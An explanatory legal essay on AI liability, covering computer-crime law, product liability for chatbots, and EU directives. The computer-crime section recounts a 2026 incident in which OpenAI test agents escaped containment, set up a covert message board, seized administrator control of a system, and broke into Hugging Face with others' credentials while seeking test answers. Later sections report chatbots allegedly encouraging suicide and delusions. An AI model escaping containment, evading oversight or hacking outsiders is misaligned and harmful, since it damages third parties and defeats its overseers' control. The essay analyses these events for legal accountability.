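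The details of a law's trigger can determine in advance whether the law will work for a new problem. In both dead ends, the trigger was a proxy that later stopped matching the harm. The use of *Agrobacterium* identified engineered crops until developers stopped needing it, and tons per year identified industrial-scale polluters until the pollutant was carbon dioxide. Lawmakers who treat the computing power used in training as a sign that an AI model is dangerous are relying on the same kind of proxy. They can reduce this risk by letting an agency change the threshold, which Congress did not let the EPA do.

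## Computer-crime law and the break-in at Hugging Face

Computer-crime law is triggered by the harm itself, entry into a computer without permission, whereas the plant-pest rule relies on a proxy. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, entered Hugging Face's computers without permission. But the statutes also require that the intruder act knowingly, and their drafters had human intruders in mind.

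### From the first warning to the shutdown

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents in a test environment meant to keep them off the open internet, without the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure their full ability. Two models took part in the intrusion, though a research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of it. Some of the test's tasks were unsolvable as set, and agents searched for the answers elsewhere. Most of what the public knows about the company's decisions comes from OpenAI's own technical report.

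By late May, agents had started leaving messages for one another on a shared internal system. Around 26 May an OpenAI team noticed an agent doing this and also saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have, but the company did not stop the runs. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to the hacking test and the improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on that board, according to *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* by Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), who also wrote a longer report on the incident for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP).

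On 5 July, after the shared system had failed under the load, another alert led responders to evidence that agents had taken administrator control of it. This time OpenAI took the system offline, revoked the agents' credentials and spent two days closing the gaps it had found. It restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood how important the message board was.

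Agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Between 10 and 13 July about 700 of them took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face, obtaining credentials for its live systems and copying four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and it told law enforcement. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was safe.

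A further alert on 19 July set off the investigation that connected the two events. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved, and told Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, about ten days after the intrusion. Tom's Hardware covered the delay in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

OpenAI stopped the hacking tests on 20 July, shut down work on the whole family of research models by 23 July, and ended training and use of the main one on 25 July. On 29 July it found one more version still running and shut that down too. Nguyen and colleagues count 64 days from the first warning to this final shutdown. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

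Outsiders can check only part of this account. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reviewed how the models behaved. Their report did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how far the compromise went or how well OpenAI investigated, the things a court would most want to know.

### How the law defines a break-in

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1986. It now protects almost any computer connected to the internet. Its most widely used provision makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding authorised access. The Act is mainly a criminal statute, but a victim may also sue for compensation and an injunction. The victim must sue within two years and must usually show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Those losses can include the cost of investigating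 the attack and restoring systems.

California's own statute, Penal Code section 502, punishes a person who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. It also covers taking data and introducing a "computer contaminant", such as a virus. Only the owner or lessee of the computer or data may bring a civil claim.

For years the dispute over the federal Act was about the meaning of "authorization", which Congress did not define. In 2008 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Lori Drew, a Missouri woman who had helped create a false MySpace profile that was used to torment a 13-year-old girl, who killed herself. The prosecutors argued that Drew had broken MySpace's terms of service and so had no authorisation to use the site. A jury convicted her of misdemeanours, but the judge threw out the verdict because the prosecutors' theory would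 let any website decide what counts as a crime. In 2011 prosecutors charged the activist Aaron Swartz after he downloaded academic articles in bulk through the network of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He faced a possible sentence of decades and killed himself in January 2013, before trial. Members of Congress then introduced a bill to narrow the Act, but it did not pass.

The Supreme Court did the narrowing instead, in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. Prosecutors argued that he exceeded his authorised access because he used it for an improper purpose. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that the Act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, and Van Buren was entitled to use the database. Justice Barrett noted that the government's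 reading would make criminals of millions of people who use a work computer for personal email. The Court compared the test to a gate that is either up or down, but left open whether a written policy could count as a gate or whether only a technical barrier could.

The Hugging Face case is easy under this test. The gate was down, and agents used other people's credentials to get into the company's live systems. It makes no difference that users had carelessly left some of those credentials in public view. The Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers would not help OpenAI much, because it protects people who test for flaws in a way designed to avoid harm, and Hugging Face had not agreed to be tested.

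*Van Buren* therefore settled the question that is least difficult in AI cases. Courts have had less reason to examine what an intruder must know, because people who break into computers nearly always know they are doing so. The closest precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program to expose weak security. It spread much faster than he had intended and disabled computers across the country. He argued that prosecutors had to prove he meant to cause that damage. The appeals court held that they only had to prove he meant to access the computers without authorisation.

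*Morris* helps a plaintiff who complains that a program did more harm than its operator planned, but it helps much less when the operator did not plan the entry. Morris wrote his program to get into strangers' machines, whereas OpenAI's staff had tried, without much success, to contain their agents.

### A suit by a bystander

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. CNBC described the suit as apparently the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its runaway systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST did not own any computer that the agents entered, so it could not sue under either computer-crime statute. It had to build its claim in stages, each with a weak point.

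California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Courts read "unlawful" to cover violations of other laws, so a plaintiff can base an unfair competition claim on a breach of Penal Code 502, even if it could not enforce that statute directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused its agents to do so, took or used data, and introduced a contaminant. As a fallback, LASST argues that OpenAI acts unfairly by leaving other people to bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. That argument does not require proof that anyone knew about the break-in, but California courts have never agreed on a single test of unfairness, so it is hard to predict how far they will accept it.

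LASST must then show that it has standing, meaning a sufficient stake in the dispute to sue. Until 2004 anybody could sue under the Unfair Competition Law, and some lawyers used it to extract settlements from small businesses over trivial breaches. Voters then restricted private suits to people who had lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack.

The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The association's staff had spent 200 hours or more helping doctors respond to an insurer's policy, and the court held that this was a loss, though it did not count time spent preparing the lawsuit itself. A doctors' association can separate the two fairly easily, but LASST is a legal organisation, and OpenAI will probably argue that LASST's response to the hack was largely preparation to sue.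 LASST would probably do worse in federal court, because the US Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that an organisation cannot create standing by spending money to oppose a defendant's conduct.

LASST also relies on a law written for AI, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code (Assembly Bill 316, or AB 316), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", so OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying that its agents acted on their own.

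The section removes one defence, but a defendant may still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability, and may still blame someone else. More importantly, the section does not prove the plaintiff's case. Section 502 requires a knowing act, and LASST must still prove one. If OpenAI says that none of its staff knew that agents were entering Hugging Face, it is denying part of the claim, not blaming the AI. The bar on that defence covers AI that caused a "harm to the plaintiff". Since the agents broke into Hugging Face rather than LASST, LASST will have to persuade the court that its own diverted time qualifies.

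LASST seeks an injunction and no damages, which the Unfair Competition Law does not give to private plaintiffs. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that the order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz he hopes the order would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models.

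An order in those words would do little to bring that about. It largely repeats the statute, a fault the magistrate judge also found in the plaintiffs' draft in the New Hampshire robocall case. It also contains the word "knowingly", so OpenAI could comply and still run its tests as it did in July. An order that required staff to halt a test as soon as an agent reached an outside system would be easier to enforce and would address what went wrong.

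To obtain any injunction, LASST must also show that the harm is likely to happen again. It points to other incidents that came to light after July, including attacks on Australian government websites and on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI has already changed its procedures and will presumably say that the danger has passed.

OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in "a serious incident" but LASST's lawsuit "completely without merit". As of early December 2026, there is no reported ruling on any of these points. LASST's case may matter less than it did in September, because California itself sued OpenAI over the attack in November (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI responded that the state's suit "appears to single out OpenAI". California's attorney general does not have to show lost money to sue under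 the Unfair Competition Law, so the state would avoid what looks like the weakest part of LASST's case. The Federal Trade Commission and several other states have opened their own investigations.

### Whose knowledge counts

LASST alleges that the agents themselves "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

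On the first theory, the agents' knowledge counts as OpenAI's, just as an employer answers for an employee who breaks the rules while doing an assigned job. The theory is appealing because the agents' messages recorded which credentials worked and where. But agency law has so far dealt with people. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, a summary of the law that judges often consult, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. An instrument has no knowledge to attribute to its user, so a court that follows the *Restatement* would look at what the humans knew.

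If a court counted an agent's knowledge as its owner's in a civil case, the same reading would apply in prosecutions, because section 502 is a criminal statute and its words mean the same thing in both. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to compare suppliers' prices, and the agent logs in to a supplier's site with a password it has found online. Under that reading, the owner would have committed a crime without knowing about the login. This would repeat the mistake of the Drew prosecution, in which a broad reading adopted for an unsympathetic defendant would have covered nearly everyone.

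The evidence about the humans is stronger but may not be enough. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. By 7 July, six weeks after the first warning, people at the company knew that agents had reached the internet against the rules, cooperated with one another and seized control of an internal system. Restarting the tests with that knowledge looks reckless.

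Knowledge requires more than recklessness, however. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case whose test courts have applied widely, the Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. OpenAI investigated in July and tried to close the gaps before restarting, which does not fit the second requirement well. LASST would have a stronger case if it could show that somebody knew the agents were using strangers' Hugging Face credentials. Agents had done this as early as 13 May, in training runs unconnected with the July attack, so the question is whether any employee noticed at the time.

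Different parts of the company also knew different things. One team saw the message board in May, but the leaders who ran the incident response in July did not understand its significance. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed jurors to add together what a bank's employees separately knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge. Other courts, including the federal appeals court in Washington in 2010, have resisted this approach because it can convict a company based on knowledge that no one in it had. LASST's case could depend on which approach a California judge prefers.

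A law that bases liability on what a company knew also gives the company a reason not to find out. LASST is using alerts from OpenAI's monitoring tools against the company, and LASST's complaint quotes OpenAI's own account of the test. A developer with no monitoring and no published report would have been much harder to sue.

### Why Hugging Face did not sue

Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff, since it owned the computers and could have sued under both statutes without LASST's difficulties over standing, but it was not a party to the September suit. On the day OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He later asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the models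 had done (TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*).

The sums make this a sensible choice. Both statutes compensate a victim for actual loss, which was probably small because the agents were mostly looking for the answers to a test. If 20 engineers spent ten working days on the response, at $1,500 a day each, the cost would be $300,000, or 0.3% of what Delangue asked for. Section 502 allows punitive damages only for malice, fraud or oppression, and Delangue had already said that he saw no malice. A lawsuit could have forced OpenAI to hand over the records he wanted, but it would have been slow, OpenAI's lawyers would have examined Hugging Face's own security, and Hugging Face would have been suing a customer.

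Hugging Face can still sue, until July 2028 under the federal Act and for about a year longer under the California one. But its decision not to sue so far shows a weakness in relying on victims to enforce computer-crime law against AI developers. The likely victims are other technology companies, which often have business reasons to settle quietly. When they do, the public learns only what the two companies choose to publish.

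A prosecutor would not need Hugging Face's cooperation in the same way, but would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person or the company intended the access. That looks unlikely on the published facts.

### Ordinary failure or new problem

Nguyen and colleagues think the company benefits from the mystery about knowledge. They object to the words "rogue", "autonomous" and "misaligned" because model outputs result from decisions that people made. They call the incident an "AI model hazard", meaning a conventional failure of operational and technical safeguards for which a company can be held accountable. In their view, investigators who begin by asking why the model behaved as it did risk building OpenAI's defence for it. A commentary in Fortune (2026) also objects to this language, noting that it is convenient for AI companies if the public believes agents act by themselves.

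OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the break-in as mainly a security issue and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that Anthropic, a rival developer, has warned that liability for autonomous AI is unsettled.

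The CITP view is more convincing for this incident. At each stage a person could have stopped the tests, and on 27 June and 7 July somebody considered the matter and let them continue. OpenAI had also left working controls off. When it later ran the research tests with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold, and its standard review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

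Nguyen and colleagues go further and say there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. This is harder to accept, because OpenAI's staff closed the gaps they had found in early July, yet agents reached the internet by another route within a day or so of the restart. The company detected nothing suspicious until 19 July. An ordinary security team that fixes a known hole does not expect the software it is testing to find a new one. A better-run company might have kept the tests shut down for longer, but it might also have been surprised once. If that happened without earlier warnings, there would be no human decision to blame, and attribution would be a real question. Some writers, including Porcaro (2026) in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would avoid that question by treating advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, for which liability is strict.

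The CITP argument also creates a problem for LASST. If the break-in came from poor containment, ignored alerts and a hasty restart, then OpenAI was careless, and the natural claim is negligence. Computer-crime law was written for people who mean to break in, and the CFAA expressly rules out civil claims for the negligent design of software. Hugging Face is best placed to bring a negligence claim. It would have to prove only that a reasonable company would have stopped the tests, even if no one at OpenAI knew that agents were inside its systems.

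## Product liability for software and chatbots

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, the trial would be about OpenAI's conduct. In a product liability case the main question is whether the product was defective, so even a careful manufacturer can lose. The modern rule comes from *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), in which a piece of wood flew out of a power tool and hit its owner in the forehead. The California Supreme Court held the manufacturer strictly liable because it had placed a defective product on the market. It reasoned that manufacturers should bear the cost of such injuries, since the people who suffer them cannot protect themselves. Most other states followed. Europe has had similar rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*.

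Product liability does not require proof of what a chatbot or its maker knew, which removes the main obstacle in the computer-crime cases. However, it applies only once a product is placed on the market, so it covers a chatbot with millions of users but not a model that its developer only tests.

### The four steps of a claim

A claimant must first show that whatever caused the harm is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. Other courts had classed aeronautical charts as products, but the court distinguished these as technical tools that pilots use like a compass. It added that software that fails to work might also be a product. A chatbot falls between the encyclopedia and the chart because it is a working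 tool whose output is words.

The plaintiff must next show a defect in manufacture, design or warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own specification, such as a cracked bottle. This category rarely matters for software, because every copy is the same. A plaintiff could argue that a single dangerous reply is a manufacturing defect, since the developer intended the model to refuse, but the chatbot suits have concentrated on design and warnings.

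Courts use two tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, and many states also require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design. California accepts either test. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant there using the risk-utility test shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

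A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a foreseeable danger when doing so would have reduced it. Warnings cost much less than redesign, so this part of the law encourages makers to print long lists of them. To limit this, the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of product liability law requires a safer design, where one is reasonable, even if the maker has warned of the danger. A warning also does little for someone who never reads it, and under Florida law a claimant who did not read the label usually loses a failure-to-warn claim.

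The plaintiff must also show that the defect caused the harm. This is difficult in suicide cases because courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the chain of causation.

Product liability covers death, injury and damage to property other than the product itself. It generally excludes pure financial loss, meaning lost money that does not result from injury or property damage. A business whose accounting software miscalculates its taxes has to rely on its contract, which usually limits the seller's liability to roughly the price of the software.

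### A risk-utility calculation for a chatbot

Suppose a companion chatbot with 10 million users contributes to four deaths a year. Its maker could add a safeguard that detects signs of suicidal intent, stops the role-play, gives the number of a crisis line and passes the conversation to a trained reviewer. Suppose this would reduce the deaths to one a year. If preventing a death is worth $13 million, close to the figure US transport officials use, the safeguard is worth $39 million a year.

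The reviewers and engineers cost $8 million a year. The detector also interrupts 400,000 harmless conversations, such as those with novelists writing a sad chapter, and each interruption costs the user the equivalent of $10, or $4 million in all. The total is $12 million, far less than $39 million, so a chatbot without the safeguard has a defective design.

A ban on users under 18 might prevent the one remaining death, an added benefit of $13 million. If 2 million teenagers each lose $50 a year in value, the ban costs $100 million, so the test does not require it. A jury might doubt the $50 figure, especially if the claimant shows that the design encourages dependence. The ban would pass the test if the true loss were below $6.50 per teenager.

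The result for the safeguard is less sensitive to error, since it needs to prevent only about one death a year to justify its cost. The maker holds nearly all the data needed to estimate how many deaths it would prevent. In California, where the maker has the burden of proof, a company that never studied the question would be in a weak position. A company that studied it and then declined the safeguard could face punitive damages. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford after hearing that it had declined cheap improvements to the Pinto's fuel system, though the judge cut the award to $3.5 million.

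### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. The defendants asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that the app was a service and that its output was protected speech. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, they also argued that software cannot be a product because it is not a tangible good.

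On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She held that Character.AI is a product to the extent that the claims arise from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained about what the characters wrote to her son. She had also complained that the app did not check users' ages, lacked a way to report problems, did not let users screen out indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Courts had already begun to separate features from content in suits over social media. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats *Garcia* as extending that approach to chatbots.

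The distinction works well for an age check, which a company could add without changing any reply, but less well for human mannerisms. A social network's design selects which posts a person sees from those other people write, whereas a chatbot's design produces the text itself, so nearly any complaint about a reply can become a complaint about training. If courts allow that, the exclusion for ideas will have little effect. If they do not, claimants will be able to sue over the controls around the model but not over the model itself.

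Google had not sold the app, but it had supplied models and computing power. Conway allowed a claim against Google as a component maker because Garcia alleged that it had substantially participated in building its models into the app.

Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared their characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court treats as protected speech, but had not explained why a language model's output expresses anybody's ideas. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls this analysis cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and notes that the First Amendment has blocked similar claims against other media for decades. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, law professor Mary Anne Franks says that the Constitution does not protect all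 speech, and that some states make it a crime to tell a person to commit suicide.

FIRE points out that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. In January 2026, before any higher court had ruled on these questions, the parties agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen it. The defendants settled four other families' cases in New York, Colorado and Texas at the same time, and ABC17 News reported that the terms were not available.

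Settling gets families money sooner and spares them a trial about a dead child's private messages, but it also keeps the public from seeing the evidence a trial would have revealed and prevents any ruling that would bind other courts. *Garcia* remains the decision of one trial judge, who assumed the allegations were true. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman suggested that early wins like this might give plaintiffs false hope, though he also thought a large number of suits might destroy the AI industry.

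### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they claim strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, and plead both again as negligence in case a court decides that ChatGPT is not a product. They also sue for wrongful death and unfair competition. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raines rely on the consumer-expectations test, arguing that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

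OpenAI's main defence is that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. In November 2025 the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", ThePrint reported.

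The evidence of earlier suicidal thoughts is serious, but it does not decide the case, because in California a defect need only be a substantial factor in the harm. The 100 referrals may help the Raines too, because they suggest that the software could detect the danger and that OpenAI had not designed it to end the conversation. OpenAI cannot argue that ChatGPT acted on its own, because California has barred that defence.

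In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The motion behind that order described eight of them, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*). Three of the five were adults, whom age checks and parental controls would not have protected. Four more people's cases were filed in San Francisco on 14 October, the same day that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly over its claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026), which filed the new private cases with other firms, expects them to join the coordinated group. Two of its clients allege that ChatGPT gave them psychosis, from which they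 are recovering.

Other cases test how far causation extends. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his belief that people were plotting against him. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause that case in favour of a related one in state court (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). He did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective. The mother's estate has its own claim, since strict liability also protects bystanders.

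A suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University involves a longer causal chain. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had drawn up a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Causation looks simpler there, but the complaint is about wrong information, which brings it uncomfortably close to the mushroom encyclopedia case.

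Courts can sometimes act before anybody dies. In April 2026 a woman who feared a former boyfriend asked a San Francisco judge to keep him off ChatGPT. Within days the judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to hand over his chat logs (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). The woman could name a specific user and danger, which most future victims cannot do.

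As of early December 2026, no jury had reportedly decided a chatbot death case. The closest comparison is the social media addiction litigation, which relies on the same argument about design. TikTok settled the first of those cases hours before jury selection in January 2026, a week after Snap settled on confidential terms (Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026)). Meta and Google's YouTube went to trial, and in March the jury found them negligent and awarded the plaintiff $6 million. Before the next trials, the companies and the teenagers suing them argued over whether jurors should hear about domestic violence in the teenagers' homes (Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*). Families in the chatbot cases can expect the same scrutiny, which gives them another reason to settle.

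### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products nationwide and create a federal claim against developers for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about safety. A business that deploys someone else's system would be liable if it substantially modified or deliberately misused it. The US attorney general, state attorneys general and injured people could sue, and developers could not use their terms of service to remove a user's rights.

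The bill, which has not become law, adapts the structure of product liability. It covers emotional distress and financial injury, which ordinary product liability mostly excludes. It is more cautious about design, and would generally require a claimant to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that a reasonable alternative design existed. A Californian with a strict liability claim would gain little from that. The bill would help most in states whose courts decided that a chatbot is a service, and it would leave stronger state laws in place.

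### Europe's new directive

The EU has settled the same question by legislation. Directive 2024/2853 defines software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or on the maker's servers. It replaces the 1985 rules for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer even if another firm built the model, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, and it cannot use a contract to escape liability to the victim.

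A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, its cybersecurity and its ability to learn after release. The maker remains responsible for defects caused by its updates, or by its failure to supply security updates, as long as it controls the software. This rule suits AI better than the older one, which assessed the product as it was when it left the factory.

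The directive's rules on evidence help claimants more than its definition of a product does. If an AI assistant deletes a family's photographs and the family presents enough facts to make its claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results, with protection for trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the loss. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the family only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The maker can try to rebut each presumption.

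A maker can also plead the development-risk defence, which applies if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. It is unclear how the defence applies when a model's individual dangerous replies are unpredictable but the type of reply is well known. Germany's highest civil court faced a similar problem in 1995, after a mineral-water bottle with an undetectable crack exploded and injured a child. The court rejected the defence because the industry knew that bottles sometimes had such cracks and exploded. On that reasoning, AI developers would have trouble using the defence for failures described in their own safety reports. Member states may restrict or remove the defence for particular kinds of product.

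The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally. It does not cover purely financial loss. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan Chase, which warned in October 2026 that customers who hand their login details to an AI agent will bear any resulting losses. If the agent empties a customer's account, the directive does not cover the loss.

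A directive takes effect through national statutes, and the states have moved at different speeds. In December 2025, for example, the German government approved a bill to replace its product liability act. People in a state that misses the deadline cannot sue a company under the directive itself, because EU law does not let a directive impose duties on private parties. They must rely on the old national rules, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the wording allows, or seek compensation from the state.

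### An agent that damages another company

Suppose that in 2027 a developer in Dublin tests an unreleased agent. The agent escapes its test environment, breaks into a haulage firm's computers and wipes the booking database, and the firm's lorries stand idle for three days. The software is a product. Nobody would expect a safe agent to do this, so the defect would be fairly easy to show, and the logs would probably prove causation.

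The claim fails anyway, for three separate reasons. The directive gives rights only to natural persons, and the haulage firm is a company. Neither of the firm's losses counts, because it used the database professionally and its lost income is financial. The developer also has a defence if it shows that it neither placed the agent on the market nor put it into service.

A customer whose private photographs were on the same server would overcome the first two objections but still face the third. The directive defines "putting into service" as the first use of a product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. If the developer already used the agent to run its own payroll in Dublin, the customer could argue that this was such a use. A test seems less likely to qualify, and a test in California would not be a use in the EU. No court has ruled on the point because the new rules do not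 yet apply.

The result is similar under American law. Strict liability applies to those who sell or distribute a product, and an internal test involves neither a sale nor distribution. The haulage firm could sue for negligence, but in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) the California Supreme Court held that local businesses could not recover income lost to a huge gas leak, because the leak had not damaged their property. The wiped database might count as property, which would distinguish the haulage firm's case. In November 2026 a California appeals court likewise upheld the dismissal of negligence claims by four school districts over the effect of social media on their pupils (Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*).

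Lawyers appear to have noticed the gap. Four advocacy groups sued five AI developers on 12 November over agents that had attacked or deceived outsiders, including a university library and the Philadelphia police. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on unfair competition law instead of product liability.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

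In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law alongside the new product rules, the AI Liability Directive, which would have applied to fault-based claims under national law. Companies could have used it, and it would have covered any loss that national law compensates, including financial loss in states that allow it. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that the defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could also have presumed that the breach caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

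In October 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, the European Parliament debated whether to bring back the AI liability rules that had been withdrawn. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that AI companies should be liable just as the maker of an exploding phone charger is. She wants a law that covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force, and that Europe needs less regulation. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has also said that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents, as Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready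 for Advanced AI?* Axel Voss, a German from Kokalari's group, is among the members who see gaps in the law, so the split does not follow party lines exactly.

Kokalari has a point about timing, since the Commission gained its power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026 and few people can yet judge how well it works. But fines under the AI Act go to public funds, so even good enforcement would not compensate the haulage firm for its database. Her best reply would be that the firm can already sue under its own country's negligence law.

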